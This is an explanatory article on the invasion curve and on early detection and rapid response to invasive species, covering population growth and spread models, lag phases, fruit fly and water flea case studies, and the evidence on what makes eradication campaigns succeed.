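# The invasion curve and early detection and rapid response for invasive species

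## What the invasion curve shows and what rapid response involves

At the end of the 1990s a small mussel, *Mytilopsis sallei*, turned up in enclosed waters in Darwin, in northern Australia, and a quick campaign wiped it out while the population was still small. Managers at Highline Lake in Colorado later tried to get rid of zebra mussels with poison and a lowered water level, but the mussels had already established themselves and the attempt failed. Egawa, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *The IPBES invasion-management framework supports informed decision-making for managing biological invasions*, cite both cases in arguing that managers should act before a species settles in. (IPBES is an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity.)

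The invasion curve is a diagram that plots the spread of an introduced species against time as a flattened S. Labels along the curve show what managers should try to achieve at each point. Early detection and rapid response (EDRR) applies to the lower end of the curve. It involves finding a new species while it occupies little ground and acting at once to remove it.

### Introduced, established and invasive species

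An introduced species lives somewhere it is not native. It becomes established once its population can sustain itself by reproducing, without new arrivals. An incursion is a newly found presence of an introduced species that nobody yet accepts as permanent.

The term "invasive" implies harm. The Victorian Government's *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010), the source of the best-known version of the curve, defines invasive species as those that human activity has carried beyond their normal range and that damage environmental, agricultural or social resources. The US federal definition also includes species that are likely to cause harm, which matters for early action because a newly found species has rarely had time to do much damage. Some writers also include native species. Fleming, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Invasive species and their impacts on agri-ecosystems*,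 count the koala as invasive where it strips vegetation in southern Victoria and on Kangaroo Island. The label also depends partly on what people value. Fleming, Ballard and colleagues point out that farmers welcome some introduced pasture grasses that spread and persist.

Most introduced species do not become serious problems. According to Egawa and colleagues, about 3,500 of the roughly 37,000 alien species now established worldwide have substantial impacts. In *Potential Environmental Weeds in Australia*, Csurhes and Edwards (1998) cite an older estimate that perhaps 5% of imported plant species become naturalised (established in the wild) and 1–2% of all introductions become weeds. They add that some species that seemed minor at first later became major problems. People responding to a new find therefore have to act while knowing little about how the species will behave in its new home.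 The Victorian Government acknowledges that risk assessments at an early stage are uncertain because neither the species' invasiveness nor its impact is apparent yet.

### Reading the diagram

The horizontal axis shows time, but the vertical axis differs between versions. The ecologists Hobbs and Humphries, who published the original in 1995, used the abundance of the invader. The Victorian version uses the area occupied, as do most later versions. A 2020 version from the South Florida Ecosystem Restoration Task Force shows control costs as well as area.

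The line starts at zero, while the species is absent. It stays low for a time after entry, climbs steeply, and levels off when the species has filled the range open to it. The Victorian version divides this course into four, each with an aim and an economic return:

| State of the invasion | Aim | Return (cost : benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Species absent | Prevention | 1:100 |
| Small number of localised populations | Eradication | 1:25 |
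| Rapid increase, many populations | Containment | 1:5–10 |
| Widespread and abundant throughout the potential range | Asset-based protection | 1:1–5 |

Prevention means keeping a species out. In Victorian policy, it also covers species that are already in the state but have not escaped into the wild, such as corn snakes kept illegally in terrariums. Once a species can reproduce and spread unassisted, any attempt to remove it counts as eradication.

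Eradication is the removal of every individual of a species from an area it is unlikely to reach again soon. The Victorian Government expects eradication to be short and to affect very little ground, so it is willing to use expensive methods that do significant short-term damage to the site.

Containment holds an established species within its present boundary or slows its spread. Crews destroy the outlying patches, which the Victorian policy calls satellite infestations, and stop the core from growing. Because this work can continue indefinitely and cover a larger area than an eradication, the policy allows less collateral damage. Containment can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails, because each year of delay spares people beyond the boundary a year of costs.

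Under the last aim, asset-based protection, managers choose a place or resource worth protecting, such as a wetland, and deal with whatever threatens it, rather than managing the species wherever it occurs. The invader may be one of several threats, along with salinity and soil erosion, and managers may reasonably leave it alone everywhere else.

Egawa and colleagues note that neither axis of the curve has units in any version. The diagram therefore doesn't show how many years the low stretch lasts or how many hectares mark the start of the steep part. The same drawing can be used for a pond weed or for an insect crossing a continent, but a manager has to get all the numbers from somewhere else.

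Without units, the curve also doesn't show which area it covers, and a species' position on the curve depends on that area. The Victorian Government says the logic can apply at any level from the nation down to a single property. A weed that the state has given up on eradicating, and now contains, may still be absent from one district and present in a few removable patches in another. The right aim is then prevention in the first district and eradication in the second, even in the same year.

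It also matters whether the curve plots area or abundance. Fleming and colleagues redraw it with population size on the vertical axis and show a case in which the population peaks, then falls to a lower level because the invader has eaten down or otherwise degraded the resources it lives on. A map of occupied area might not show this decline. Damage does not have to rise in proportion to either measure. It may reach a ceiling early or go unnoticed until the population passes some threshold, and for many species nobody has measured the relationship. Fleming and colleagues give the example of wild dogs, whose numbers do not simply predict the cost of lost livestock.

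Fleming and colleagues object more strongly to the top of the curve, where the aim is to protect selected assets. This works adequately for a pest with a well-defined range and a slow-moving front, but poorly for wild dogs and plants with wind-blown seed, because the animals or seeds travel beyond the edges of the asset. For such species, the researchers expect that protecting assets alone will lead to a wider distribution and higher costs. They suggest first reducing the regional population to a density at which containment becomes possible again. The proposal is hypothetical and they say it needs more work, but it shows that the aims could follow a different order from the one printed on the curve.

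### Where the diagram came from

Hobbs and Humphries were writing about land plants, and most of the experience behind later versions of the curve also comes from land plants. The idea was common among Australian weed managers in the 1990s. In a report funded by the federal environment agency, Csurhes and Edwards complained that agencies had put most of their resources into weeds that were already widespread. Meanwhile, species that could have been removed cheaply when they first appeared had spread over thousands of hectares. As a remedy, Csurhes and Edwards listed plants that were still localised and had a record as weeds overseas.

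By 2008, training material in the United States was matching stages of invasion to management aims. *Plant Invasions*, a page from the US Fish and Wildlife Service that cites Hobbs and Humphries, advised containment once a population had begun to colonise. For naturalised plants, it suggested restoring small areas of high value.

In 2010 the Victorian Government added four return ratios to the curve, arguing that a dollar spent early in an invasion achieves more than a dollar spent later. The policy makes an exception for biological control, the release of a natural enemy of the pest. Biological control usually comes late in an invasion, but in an assessment of Australian weed programmes since 1903, its estimated return was about $23 for every dollar spent, which would place it next to eradication on the curve's scale. Egawa and colleagues describe the four ratios as supposition.

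The Victorian drawing then spread widely, and Fleming and colleagues called it the most frequently presented diagram of its kind in the field. In *A heuristic framework for invasive species research planning and measurement* (2018), Harris, Elliott and colleagues used its stages to work out where research money should go in Tasmania. A regional plan in Victoria, the *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020-2030*, reprinted it with the same four ratios and noted that they were "indicative only".

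IPBES published a redesigned invasion curve in 2023, which Egawa and colleagues explain. It drops the ratios, adds preparedness to prevention, and uses dashed lines to show how the curve should bend if management works. The largest change is a second panel for the sea and other connected waters, where larvae and spores drift unseen and the water carries invasive species from untreated areas into treated ones. Only prevention has proved consistently effective in these waters. Eradication has worked in a few places, including Darwin, where the water is enclosed and the organism barely moves.

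### The steps of early detection and rapid response

EDRR applies to the low part of the curve, including the lag phase, when a newly arrived population stays small or unnoticed. Accounts divide the process differently, but it involves eight basic steps.

1. Surveillance. An agency searches or sets traps for species it expects (active surveillance), or a grower, angler or walker notices something odd (passive surveillance). A watch list of likely arrivals narrows the search.
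2. Report. The finder passes the sighting to an office that can act on it, ideally with an exact location and a specimen.
3. Identification. A specialist confirms the species. This sounds trivial and often is not, since for many groups of organisms there are few specialists and more than one naming convention.
4. Delimitation. Crews search outward from the first find until they know the full extent of the infestation. Officials may restrict the movement of people, vehicles or goods in the meantime.
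5. Decision. Officials weigh the harm the species could do against the chance that removal will succeed, and choose an aim.
6. Authority and funds. The responders need legal power to close sites, seize goods or apply pesticide, and they need money quickly.
7. Treatment. Crews trap, poison, dig out or otherwise kill the target, survey the surroundings, and treat again where they find survivors.
8. Proof of absence. Searching continues after the last find, for a period that depends on the biology of the organism. The Victorian Government accepts eradication when recommended survey methods have detected nothing for a defined time, which is as close to proof as anyone gets.

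The National Invasive Species Council (2022), which coordinates US federal agencies' work on invasive species, groups the response itself into assessment, treatment and follow-up. It treats funding, legal compliance, public communication and data as needs throughout. In practice, the steps overlap, and responders return to earlier ones as they learn more. For instance, a quarantine may have to start before anyone knows how far it should extend.

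Even a simple response can need several agencies. In early 2021, mussels from the zebra mussel's family turned up in imported moss balls on sale in the United States. According to the National Invasive Species Council, the agriculture department's inspection service used import permits to restrict the trade to two ports of entry, customs officers stepped up inspections there, and the Fish and Wildlife Service seized the moss balls.

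Agriculture has had systems of this kind for longer than nature conservation has. The Interior Department (2024) presented its work on a national EDRR framework as a complement to existing systems for agricultural pests and pathogens.

Official definitions of rapid response mostly don't specify how fast it must be. Lodge and colleagues wrote in 2006 that work must proceed within weeks, or at most one to two years, for eradication to succeed. The aim is also loosely defined. The National Invasive Species Council allows containment as a possible outcome, and in that sense rapid response begins to overlap with ordinary pest management. The narrower sense, in which responders try to remove the species altogether, fits the curve better.

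### Three claims in one drawing

The invasion curve combines three claims: populations grow in an S shape, eradication becomes less feasible as they grow, and costs rise. Each claim could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

The S shape of the invasion curve is a biological claim about how a species spreads. Testing it requires dated records of where a species was each year, preferably from places where nobody was trying to control it.

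Judging whether eradication is feasible requires evidence from campaigns that failed as well as those that worked. Area is probably not the only factor. A crew may spend years failing to eradicate even a tiny patch of weeds if the seeds survive in the soil, and Egawa and colleagues report that success against such plants is infrequent. By contrast, rats can occupy every part of a small island, which puts them at the top of the curve for that island, yet teams have removed them from islands around New Zealand and from Isola delle Femmine in Italy.

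Versions of the invasion curve measure cost differently. The South Florida version plots what control costs. The Victorian ratios give benefit per dollar, which can fall because control becomes more expensive or because there is less left to save. Even early action can be expensive. Egawa and colleagues observe that killing a small population usually costs little, but the surveillance needed to confirm that it is gone can raise the total cost substantially.

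## How an introduced population stays unseen and then spreads

A very simple model of population growth produces the S shape of the invasion curve. Suppose that each individual leaves, on average, the same number of surviving offspring every year. The population then grows exponentially: N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting number and r is the growth rate. At r = 0.69 a year, numbers double yearly. Nothing can keep that up for long, so the logistic model adds a ceiling K, the number the habitat can support:

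dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

While N is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth slows to a stop.

Ten beetles that at first double yearly, in a habitat with room for a million, take ten years to reach 1% of that number and then only about thirteen more to get from 1% to 99%. The growth rate per beetle is highest in the first decade, but an ordinary graph looks flat over those years, and a manager might conclude that the population was hardly growing.

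### From numbers to area

The Victorian version of the curve plots area, and area follows a different rule. The simplest spread model adds random movement to growth. Its diffusion coefficient, D, measures how far individuals wander: at D = 1 square kilometre a year, an individual typically ends the year about 2 km from where it started. Wandering carries a few individuals past the edge of the occupied area, where they multiply. After a while the edge moves outward at a constant speed:

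c = 2√(rD)

The formula follows from how the population grows and spreads at its leading edge, where density is too low for crowding to matter. If density there falls off with distance x as e^(−sx), the front advances at a speed of r/s + Ds. A steep front moves mainly because individuals diffuse out of it, and a shallow one mainly because the few already ahead are multiplying. The speed is lowest when s = √(r/D), where it equals 2√(rD), and the front of a population released in one place eventually advances at that minimum.

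With a growth rate r of 0.69 a year and a diffusion coefficient D of 1 square kilometre a year, the front moves about 1.7 kilometres a year. The species occupies about 217 square kilometres after 5 years and 867 after 10, because the area grows with the square of time. The front's speed depends on the square root of the growth rate, so partial control that halves the growth rate slows the front by only 29%.

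Real invasions are less regular. In *The spread of non-native species*, Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues (2025) report that the house sparrow expanded its range by 6 to over 100 km a year in Australia, but averaged 17 km a year in the United States and 28 in Europe. A species therefore has no single rate of spread. Their more general model replaces D with a dispersal kernel, the probability that an individual starting at one place ends up at another. The model calculates next year's density at a given spot by adding up the offspring produced everywhere, each weighted by its chance of landing there. The front still settles to a constant speed if very long moves are rare enough, but keeps accelerating if they are common enough.

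Long jumps also start secondary colonies ahead of the front, and each of these expands in turn. Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues, in *Living on the edge*, call this combination of local diffusion and long jumps a stratified front. Suppose, using the numbers above, that vehicles carry the species to five distant places in year 5, and that the new colonies are too far apart to merge. By year 10 the colonies together cover about 1,080 square kilometres, more than the parent population's 867. Containment crews therefore target satellite infestations as well as working inward from the main boundary.

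### What an earlier find is worth

Let T be the detection threshold, the population size at which a given kind of surveillance is likely to detect the species. A population that starts at N₀ individuals and grows exponentially at rate r per year reaches T after ln(T/N₀)/r years. Lowering the threshold by a factor of k brings detection forward by ln(k)/r years. If the population doubles every year, detecting it at 100 individuals instead of 1,600 gains four years, because a sixteenfold increase takes four doublings.

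For a given growth rate, the time gained depends only on the ratio between the old and new thresholds, so going from 160 individuals to 10 would gain the same four years. For a slow-growing species with r = 0.1 a year, the same sixteenfold improvement gains nearly 28 years. Each extra year is also harder to gain. With yearly doubling, it requires halving the threshold again, and the chance that a single sample contains the species falls exponentially as the population shrinks, according to *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations* (Spear, Walsh and colleagues, 2021). DNA traces, sentinel sites and public reports are all used to try to lower T at an affordable cost.

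The calculation is different if detection depends on the area occupied rather than the number of individuals. When a population's edge advances at a constant speed, the time it has been spreading is proportional to the square root of the area it occupies, so finding the species at 217 square kilometres instead of 867 means finding it five years earlier.

Both calculations assume that the population grows steadily from the day it arrives. Many populations apparently don't.

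### Why a population may stay small

In *Lag times and exotic species*, Crooks (2005) distinguishes inherent lags from prolonged ones. An inherent lag is the flat-looking start of exponential growth, like the beetles' first decade. A prolonged lag lasts longer than growth alone would explain, and it can end when the invader or its surroundings change. In *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens (2015) reject the inherent lag as a category, arguing that an exponential curve has the same growth rate throughout and so contains no separate lag.

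The distinction is partly a matter of terminology, but it has practical consequences. A manager who knows the growth rate, r, can estimate when an exponentially growing population will become conspicuous, but no one can make that estimate for a population that will spread only after something changes. Crooks concluded that a long quiet period is a poor predictor of later behavior and that managers should assume any introduced species could become harmful.

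An introduced population may grow slowly at first because of an Allee effect, in which growth per individual falls at low numbers, for instance because males and females rarely meet. Other populations lack a partner species. Spear and colleagues describe three kinds of fig tree in Florida that could not reproduce because the local fig wasps did not pollinate them. Decades later the trees' own pollinating wasps arrived, and the figs began to spread and strangle native trees.

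Climate can hold a species back in one place but not another. Common cordgrass multiplied soon after its introduction to the southern Wadden Sea, but it stayed scarce for years around the island of Sylt in the cooler north. Researchers there suggested that it began to spread quickly about 15 years after its introduction, once spring water temperatures passed the thresholds for germination (4°C) and photosynthesis (7°C).

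Changes in land use or the food web can also allow an introduced species to spread, including changes that conservationists make on purpose. Fennel had persisted in small patches on Santa Cruz Island, California, for over a century, then spread after grazing livestock were removed. On Bird Island in the Seychelles, eradicating rats set off an outbreak of crazy ants.

Genetic change is another plausible cause of the lag, since a population may need time to adapt to a new environment. The evidence for such change is clearer in populations that are already spreading. *Living on the edge* describes cane toads whose bodies evolved in ways that sped up the invasion, while toads at the leading edge became less fertile. Hyndman and colleagues say that direct evidence for the mechanism that ended any particular lag is rare.

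The best-documented case is probably that of the spiny water flea, a small predatory crustacean, in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin. Scientists had sampled the lake's zooplankton every two weeks in the open-water season since 1976, but had not reported the species before a student class hauled up a net full of it in 2009. It therefore appeared to have just arrived. That autumn its density reached 300 per cubic metre.

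Walsh, Munoz and Vander Zanden (2016), in *Outbreak of an undetected invasive species triggered by a climate anomaly*, found the water flea's tail spines in a core of lake-bed mud, in layers going back to 1994, give or take five years. Half of the monitoring programme's samples are stored uncounted, and among these the researchers found two water fleas from before 2009.

They also built a population model driven by the lake's temperature records. The species does best at temperatures up to 25°C, and Lake Mendota normally gets hotter than that in summer. In the model, the population stayed tiny until 2009, which had the coolest July since at least 1895, and then exploded. It laid so many resting eggs in the sediment that it remained abundant when ordinary summers returned. The model leaves out crowding, so its absolute numbers mean little, but the spines are evidence that doesn't depend on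 the model.

Spear and colleagues call such a population a sleeper, meaning that it is established, scarce and apparently harmless but could become invasive if its environment changes. They suspect that sleepers are common, because most populations of most species are small, even among notorious invaders, and small populations are the ones that surveys miss. For a sleeper, ln(k)/r understates the value of sensitive surveillance. A more thorough search of Lake Mendota could have found the water flea a decade or more before the outbreak.

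### Measuring lags, and mistaking poor records for them

Most studies of lags concern plants, because botanists keep dated specimens. Kowarik (1995), in *Sind nichteinheimische Pflanzenarten ein Problem für den Naturschutz?*, compared the years in which 184 foreign tree and shrub species were first planted in Berlin and Brandenburg with the years in which they first spread by themselves. He attributed the many late starts to open ground left by wartime destruction and to a warming climate. He warned that more species would follow and named the foxglove tree, *Paulownia tomentosa*, as a candidate. According to a footnote, one was growing wild against a house wall in central Berlin in October 1995.

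Kowarik's average of 147 years measures the wait before a plant first escapes, which comes before the flat part of the invasion curve. It leaves out species that have yet to escape. Escape often doesn't lead to establishment. Of the 182 species that began to spread in Berlin, 16% died out again and another 53% had not established themselves. Duncan (2021), in *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations*, expects the lag before escape to shorten as horticultural activity increases.

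Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010), in *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, used herbarium specimens of 105 weeds in New Zealand to measure the lag between arrival and rapid spread. They plotted the running total of specimens for each weed and looked for a point where the line bent upward. Larkin (2012), in *Lengths and correlates of lag phases in upper-Midwest plant invasions*, applied the method in the United States. Both studies found lags in most cases.

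Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed both data sets and found that most of the lags disappeared. A running total carries every earlier error forward, so its points are not independent, and standard tests greatly overstate the evidence for a bend. The fitted curves also implied that botanists suddenly began collecting a species faster when its lag ended, even though it would still have been rare. Hyndman and colleagues instead modelled the number of specimens collected each year, adjusting for the total number of foreign plants collected that year. They accepted a lag only if the adjusted rate stayed constant for a time and then rose. Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024), in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, applied the same approach to 5,711 records from nine regions, each covering one species in one region.

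| Study | Interval measured | Share with a lag | Average lag, where present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowarik, Berlin and Brandenburg | First planting to first spread in the wild | Not tested | 147 years |
| Aikio and colleagues, New Zealand | First specimen to faster rise in running total | Nearly all | 20–30 years |
| Hyndman and colleagues, New Zealand | First specimen to rise in yearly rate | 28% | 25 years |
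| Hyndman and colleagues, US Midwest | First specimen to rise in yearly rate | 40% | 33 years |
| Robeck and colleagues, nine regions | First specimen to rise in yearly rate | 35% | 40 years |

Even the lower figures are uncertain. Hyndman and colleagues estimated a lag of 92 years for Yorkshire fog, a pasture grass, on New Zealand's South Island, but nobody collected a specimen for more than 60 of those years. When they treated years without specimens as missing data rather than as evidence of scarcity, the lag disappeared. Across all the New Zealand cases, the same change reduced the share with lags from 28% to 12%. European sea rocket in Australia had an apparent lag of 52 years, ending in 1949, but specimens from three states show that it was already spreading along the south coast by then.

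The first record of a species can be later or earlier than its actual arrival. In South Africa, the first herbarium specimen of serrated tussock, a South American grass, dates from 1952, though farmers knew the plant before 1930. In Australia, Robeck and colleagues calculated a lag of 221 years for the same grass, the longest they found there, counting from a first record in 1770. Britain founded its first Australian colony in 1788, so the 1770 date seems more likely to be a database error than the start of a real two-century lag.

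The tests can also miss real lags, because many of the series are short and full of gaps. Long lags probably happen in a substantial minority of plant invasions, but nobody knows the share with any precision.

It is also hard to predict which species will lag. Of the 1,292 species that Robeck and colleagues could compare across regions, 12% lagged in every region, 30% in none, and 58% in only some. A weed that spread immediately in one country may not spread for decades in another.

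Robeck and colleagues think that many lagging plants begin in a poor climate and spread rapidly once they reach a better one. In 81% of the 553 species with enough records, the average climate at collection sites shifted significantly after the lag. Because any spreading plant meets new climates, they also split the records of species without lags into artificial early and late phases, and found smaller shifts. This is decent evidence for their explanation, but the shifts in lagging species were also smaller where the lag period had more specimens. That would happen if sparse early collecting exaggerated the shifts, and they don't rule out a sampling effect.

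### The Californian fruit fly dispute

The Mediterranean fruit fly, or medfly, lays its eggs in hundreds of kinds of fruit. Trappers first caught it in southern California in 1975, and it has turned up in the state many times since. Officials treat each outbreak as a new arrival, spray or release sterile flies until the traps stay empty, and declare the area free of medflies again. *From trickle to flood* (Papadopoulos, Plant and Carey, 2013) reports that various species of tropical fruit fly were the targets of 243 of the 274 eradication projects that California began between 1982 and 2007.

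The entomologist James Carey had argued since the 1990s that the medfly had never left California. In the 2013 paper, he and his colleagues extended this argument to other species. They mapped catches of 11,386 flies at more than 3,348 locations in 330 cities and concluded that at least five species, and perhaps nine or more, were established in populations almost too small to detect. A later conference abstract, *Tephritid fruit flies below the radar*, uses more than 60 years of detections to argue that these flies usually stay scarce in California and spread slowly.

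Gutierrez (2014), in *Comments on the concept of ultra low, cryptic tropical fruit fly populations*, replied that repeated catches in the same areas prove little, because flies would also keep turning up there if trade kept bringing them in and they kept failing to establish. He asked why the medfly, if it was established, had not built up measurable, continuous populations in more than 35 years, when the olive fly had spread. Two 2017 papers, *Can polyphagous invasive tephritid pest populations escape detection for years* by McInnis, Hendrichs and colleagues and *To Repeat* by Shelly, Lance and colleagues, returned to the question of whether such flies could go unnoticed for so long in a good climate with plenty of fruit.

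The growth equation makes that question difficult for Carey's side. Ten flies that doubled only once a year would number over 10,000 after a decade, and medflies breed much faster. Something must therefore be keeping any hidden population small, and the obvious candidate is the treatment itself. In 1994 the authorities also began releasing sterile medflies around Los Angeles as a preventive measure, so that wild females would mate with them and produce no offspring. Repeated suppression could keep a surviving population small without eradicating it, but it could equally well eradicate each new introduction.

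Spear and colleagues agree with Carey that the Californian flies are an example of a sleeper population, which is more than the evidence supports. At Lake Mendota the mud preserved a record independent of the nets, but the case for persistence in California rests on modelling and on the pattern of catches, which repeated incursions could also explain. *Review of surveillance systems for tephritid fruit fly threats* (2023) reports that most researchers and authorities favour the explanation that flies arrive repeatedly and that trapping and treatment then stop them. The state runs about 95,000 fruit fly traps. Among economically important species, the review accepts only the olive fly as established.

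The answer affects where money should go. Tighter border controls would help if the flies keep arriving, and California's are less strict than those of Australia and New Zealand. But if the flies never left, border controls miss the main source of outbreaks, and more than 250 emergency eradication projects have suppressed the flies without eradicating them.

### Allee effects and eradication

An Allee effect can be weak, so that a small population merely grows more slowly, or strong, so that it shrinks. A common way to write the strong version adds a threshold A to the logistic equation (at least one model of AI agents also uses an Allee effect):

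dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

When N is below A, the last bracket is negative and the population dies out without further control, which makes eradication far easier. Suppose a crew kills 96% of 1,000 insects, leaving 40. With yearly doubling and no Allee effect, the population returns to 1,000 in under five years. If there is an Allee threshold of 50, the survivors die out on their own, and the crew doesn't have to find the last insect, which is usually the most expensive to find.

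Managers can also try to create the trouble mating that a rare species faces. Spreading large amounts of synthetic sex attractant over an area keeps males from finding females, and releasing sterile males leads females to mate without producing offspring. Both methods work better when the wild population is already small.

In the 1990s, volunteers at Cayucos, California, used a related threshold against a South African worm that lives in the shells of sea snails. They removed 1.6 million large snails so that the worm's larvae would rarely find a new host. No test snails picked up the worm over the next two years.

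Strong Allee effects can also slow spread. According to *Living on the edge*, they can stop an invasion front where habitat is patchy, even if there is suitable habitat beyond it, because the few individuals that cross never reach the threshold above which a population can grow.

There are reasons to doubt that many invaders are prone to collapse when their populations are small. Spear and colleagues point out that it is normal for species in nature to stay scarce for a long time, which would be odd if small populations usually collapsed. They add that transport to a new place can favour species able to reproduce from small numbers. The spiny water flea reproduces mostly without mating, so a single female can start a population. Many plants can fertilise themselves, but Robeck and colleagues found that only 18% of plants with lags of over 100 years were self-fertilising. This fits the idea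 that trouble finding mates prolongs lags, but it also suggests that species without this trouble get through the vulnerable stage quickly.

All of this evidence is indirect, because an Allee effect operates at population sizes that surveys seldom detect, and ecologists can rarely measure one in a new invader. Unless someone has measured the threshold for that species, a crew can't safely stop treatment while any individuals remain.

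## How well the evidence supports the curve

The equations for growth and spread give an S-shaped curve when conditions stay steady, but few people have checked that prediction against large sets of field records. There is more evidence that eradication becomes harder and more expensive as a species spreads, although most of it comes from campaigns that someone thought were worth trying.

### The S shape

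According to Egawa and colleagues, populations of various invasive land plants follow the curve closely. Haubrock, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) tested it on an animal, the New Zealand mud snail, which has invaded fresh waters in almost all of Europe. In *Invasion impacts and dynamics of a European-wide introduced species*, they analysed snail counts from 306 European sites between 1979 and 2020. They added up the snails over time rather than plotting the area occupied, because they held that damage depends on cumulative abundance. In 59% of the populations, the running total grew exponentially after the first record and then levelled off. They estimated that impact peaked about two decades after first detection.

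This is weaker support than it sounds, because a running total can't fall. If the yearly counts at a site are 1, 10, 100, 10 and 1, the total goes 1, 11, 111, 121, 122. Those totals form an S-shaped curve even though the population has crashed. Haubrock and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to a rapid decline in abundance. On a graph of abundance, like Hobbs and Humphries' original diagram, the curve for such a population would rise and then fall. About four in ten populations didn't fit even the cumulative version.

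Local conditions seem to matter a lot. The snails multiplied more slowly at higher latitudes and where runoff was low. *Biological invasions are a population-level rather than a species-level phenomenon* (2024) reports that Europe's non-native freshwater invertebrates also differ widely between populations and regions.

Ecologists disagree about how often invaders boom and then crash. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, by Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, cites one review that calls spontaneous crashes a minor phenomenon and later work that calls them common. The disagreement matters because a manager who expects a crash may decide to wait for it.

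Some of the confusion arises because crashes are usually measured by comparing the highest count with the lowest one after it. Strayer and colleagues tried this on simulated populations and often found crashes that they had not built into the simulations. The highest count in a noisy series is partly due to chance, so later counts will usually be lower. A steady population whose counts vary between 50 and 200 can appear to have lost 75% of its members. Some published crashes are probably spurious for this reason.

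A real crash doesn't always end the damage either. In much of the Great Lakes, zebra mussels declined because a related invader, the quagga mussel, displaced them. The combined population and its effects on the lakes grew much larger. In the Hudson River, the yearly death rate of zebra mussels rose from 46% to over 99% in the first 20 years of the invasion, partly because native crabs ate more of them, but enough young mussels replaced the dead to keep the population from falling.

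For marine species, the larger problem is with the management aims printed along the curve. Egawa and colleagues report that people often discover a new marine species only after it has spread widely. A marine invader may well stay scarce for a long time, but that period has often ended before anyone could act.

### Area and the chance of eradication

The best-known size thresholds for eradication come from Californian weeds. *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?* (Rejmánek and Pitcairn, 2002) compared 53 infestations of 18 species that the state was trying to eradicate. Crews had eliminated 24 and were still working on 29. They had usually succeeded where the weed covered less than 1 hectare. They had eliminated a quarter to a third of infestations between 1 and 1,000 hectares, and none above 1,000 hectares. Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought eradication very unlikely above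 that size with the resources agencies typically commit.

However, an unfinished campaign may still succeed. Large infestations probably take longer to clear, so a survey on any given date will find fewer of them finished, even if crews eventually clear them all. The thresholds therefore partly reflect how long the work takes.

They also don't apply to every weed. *Eradication of Exotic Weeds in Australia* (Hester, Odom and colleagues, 2004) reports data on 12 programmes, with one success above 1,000 hectares. This was kochia, and the cost figures imply an infestation of about 2,200 hectares. The plant arrived in Western Australia in 1990 as seed for sowing on salty farmland. Dead kochia plants break off and tumble across open country, scattering seed, but these grew in well-defined places, fences stopped most of the tumbling, and eradication began in 1991. By contrast, an infestation of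 seroty weed south of Brisbane covered half a hectare before treatment began and took 18 years to eradicate.

Mammals leave no seeds in the soil, and people have removed them from far larger areas. *The large-scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* (Robertson, Adriaens and colleagues, 2017) includes the British campaign against the coypu, a large South American rodent. The campaign covered 19,210 square kilometres, more than 1,900 times the upper Californian threshold.

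### What predicted success

Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, compiled data on 136 eradication campaigns in 26 countries against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. The earliest began in 1914, though 71% started after 1990. Officials had declared 66 of them (49%) successful. The researchers tested four factors that experts often consider important: the size of the infestation, the speed of the reaction, the level of preparation, and whether the campaign was on an island.

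Few records gave the infested area, so the researchers sorted infestations into four size classes. A local infestation had one isolated focus, such as a single glasshouse, field or group of trees. A regional one had up to ten foci, and a national one usually had more. An international one crossed a national border or, in the United States and Canada, a state or provincial one. The researchers measured reaction time from the organism's arrival, or from the first record if nobody knew when it had arrived, to the start of the campaign. They ranked preparedness by the documents available when the pest turned up, from none to a plan for eradicating that species.

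Their model estimated how each factor changed the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure). It allowed for the likelihood that campaigns against the same species would have similar outcomes.

| Factor | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Larger infestation | −0.56 | −0.98 to −0.14 |
| Slower reaction | −0.17 | −0.57 to 0.23 |
| Better preparation | 0.25 | −0.16 to 0.66 |
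| Island location | In none of the models retained | |

Infestation size is the only factor whose interval excludes zero. Its estimate is −0.56 per standard deviation, which is about one step on the four-step size scale, so each step up multiplies the odds of success by about e^(−0.56), or 0.57. If a campaign against a local infestation had a 50% chance of success, one against a regional infestation of the same species would have a chance of about 36%. Still, 32% of campaigns against national infestations succeeded.

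Pluess and colleagues describe reaction time as unrelated to success, but their data are compatible with either no effect or an effect as large as that of size. The estimate is in the expected direction, and its interval extends to −0.57, slightly beyond the central estimate for size. The campaigns also differed little in speed, as 74% began within a year. Where reaction time was measured from the first record, a "quick" reaction may have come years after the species arrived.

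Pluess and colleagues also counted every campaign still running in December 2009 as a failure. Many large campaigns are probably slow, so this rule may explain some of the apparent effect of size. At least one entry also looks wrong. The only campaign in the data set against the painted apple moth has a success rate of zero, yet the paper's introduction mentions New Zealand's eradication of that moth.

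The finding on preparation may have arisen because the researchers could see whether an agency had a plan but not whether it carried the plan out. They suspect that carrying it out matters more.

The island result does not cover the many successful campaigns against rats and goats on islands, because the data set contains no vertebrates. It also treats the whole of New Zealand as an island. Pluess and colleagues cite a database of 952 attempts to remove vertebrates from islands, with 784 successes and 88 failures, and give the success rate as 89.9%. That rate leaves out 80 attempts with neither result. If those count as failures, as unfinished campaigns do in the 136-campaign data set, the rate is 82%. This is still far above 49%, and even further above the 4 successes in 30 plant eradication projects on the Galápagos Islands. The kind of organism appears to matter more than whether it lives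 on an island.

A second paper from the same group, *Which factors affect the success or failure of eradication campaigns against alien species?* (2012), covers 173 campaigns, about half of them successful. It uses classification trees, which repeatedly split the campaigns into groups with different success rates. Campaigns in greenhouses and other man-made habitats succeeded more often than those in natural or semi-natural ones. This time the researchers did find that campaigns were more likely to succeed if they started within four years of the problem being noticed. The two papers are compatible if a delay of a few months matters little and a delay of several years matters more.

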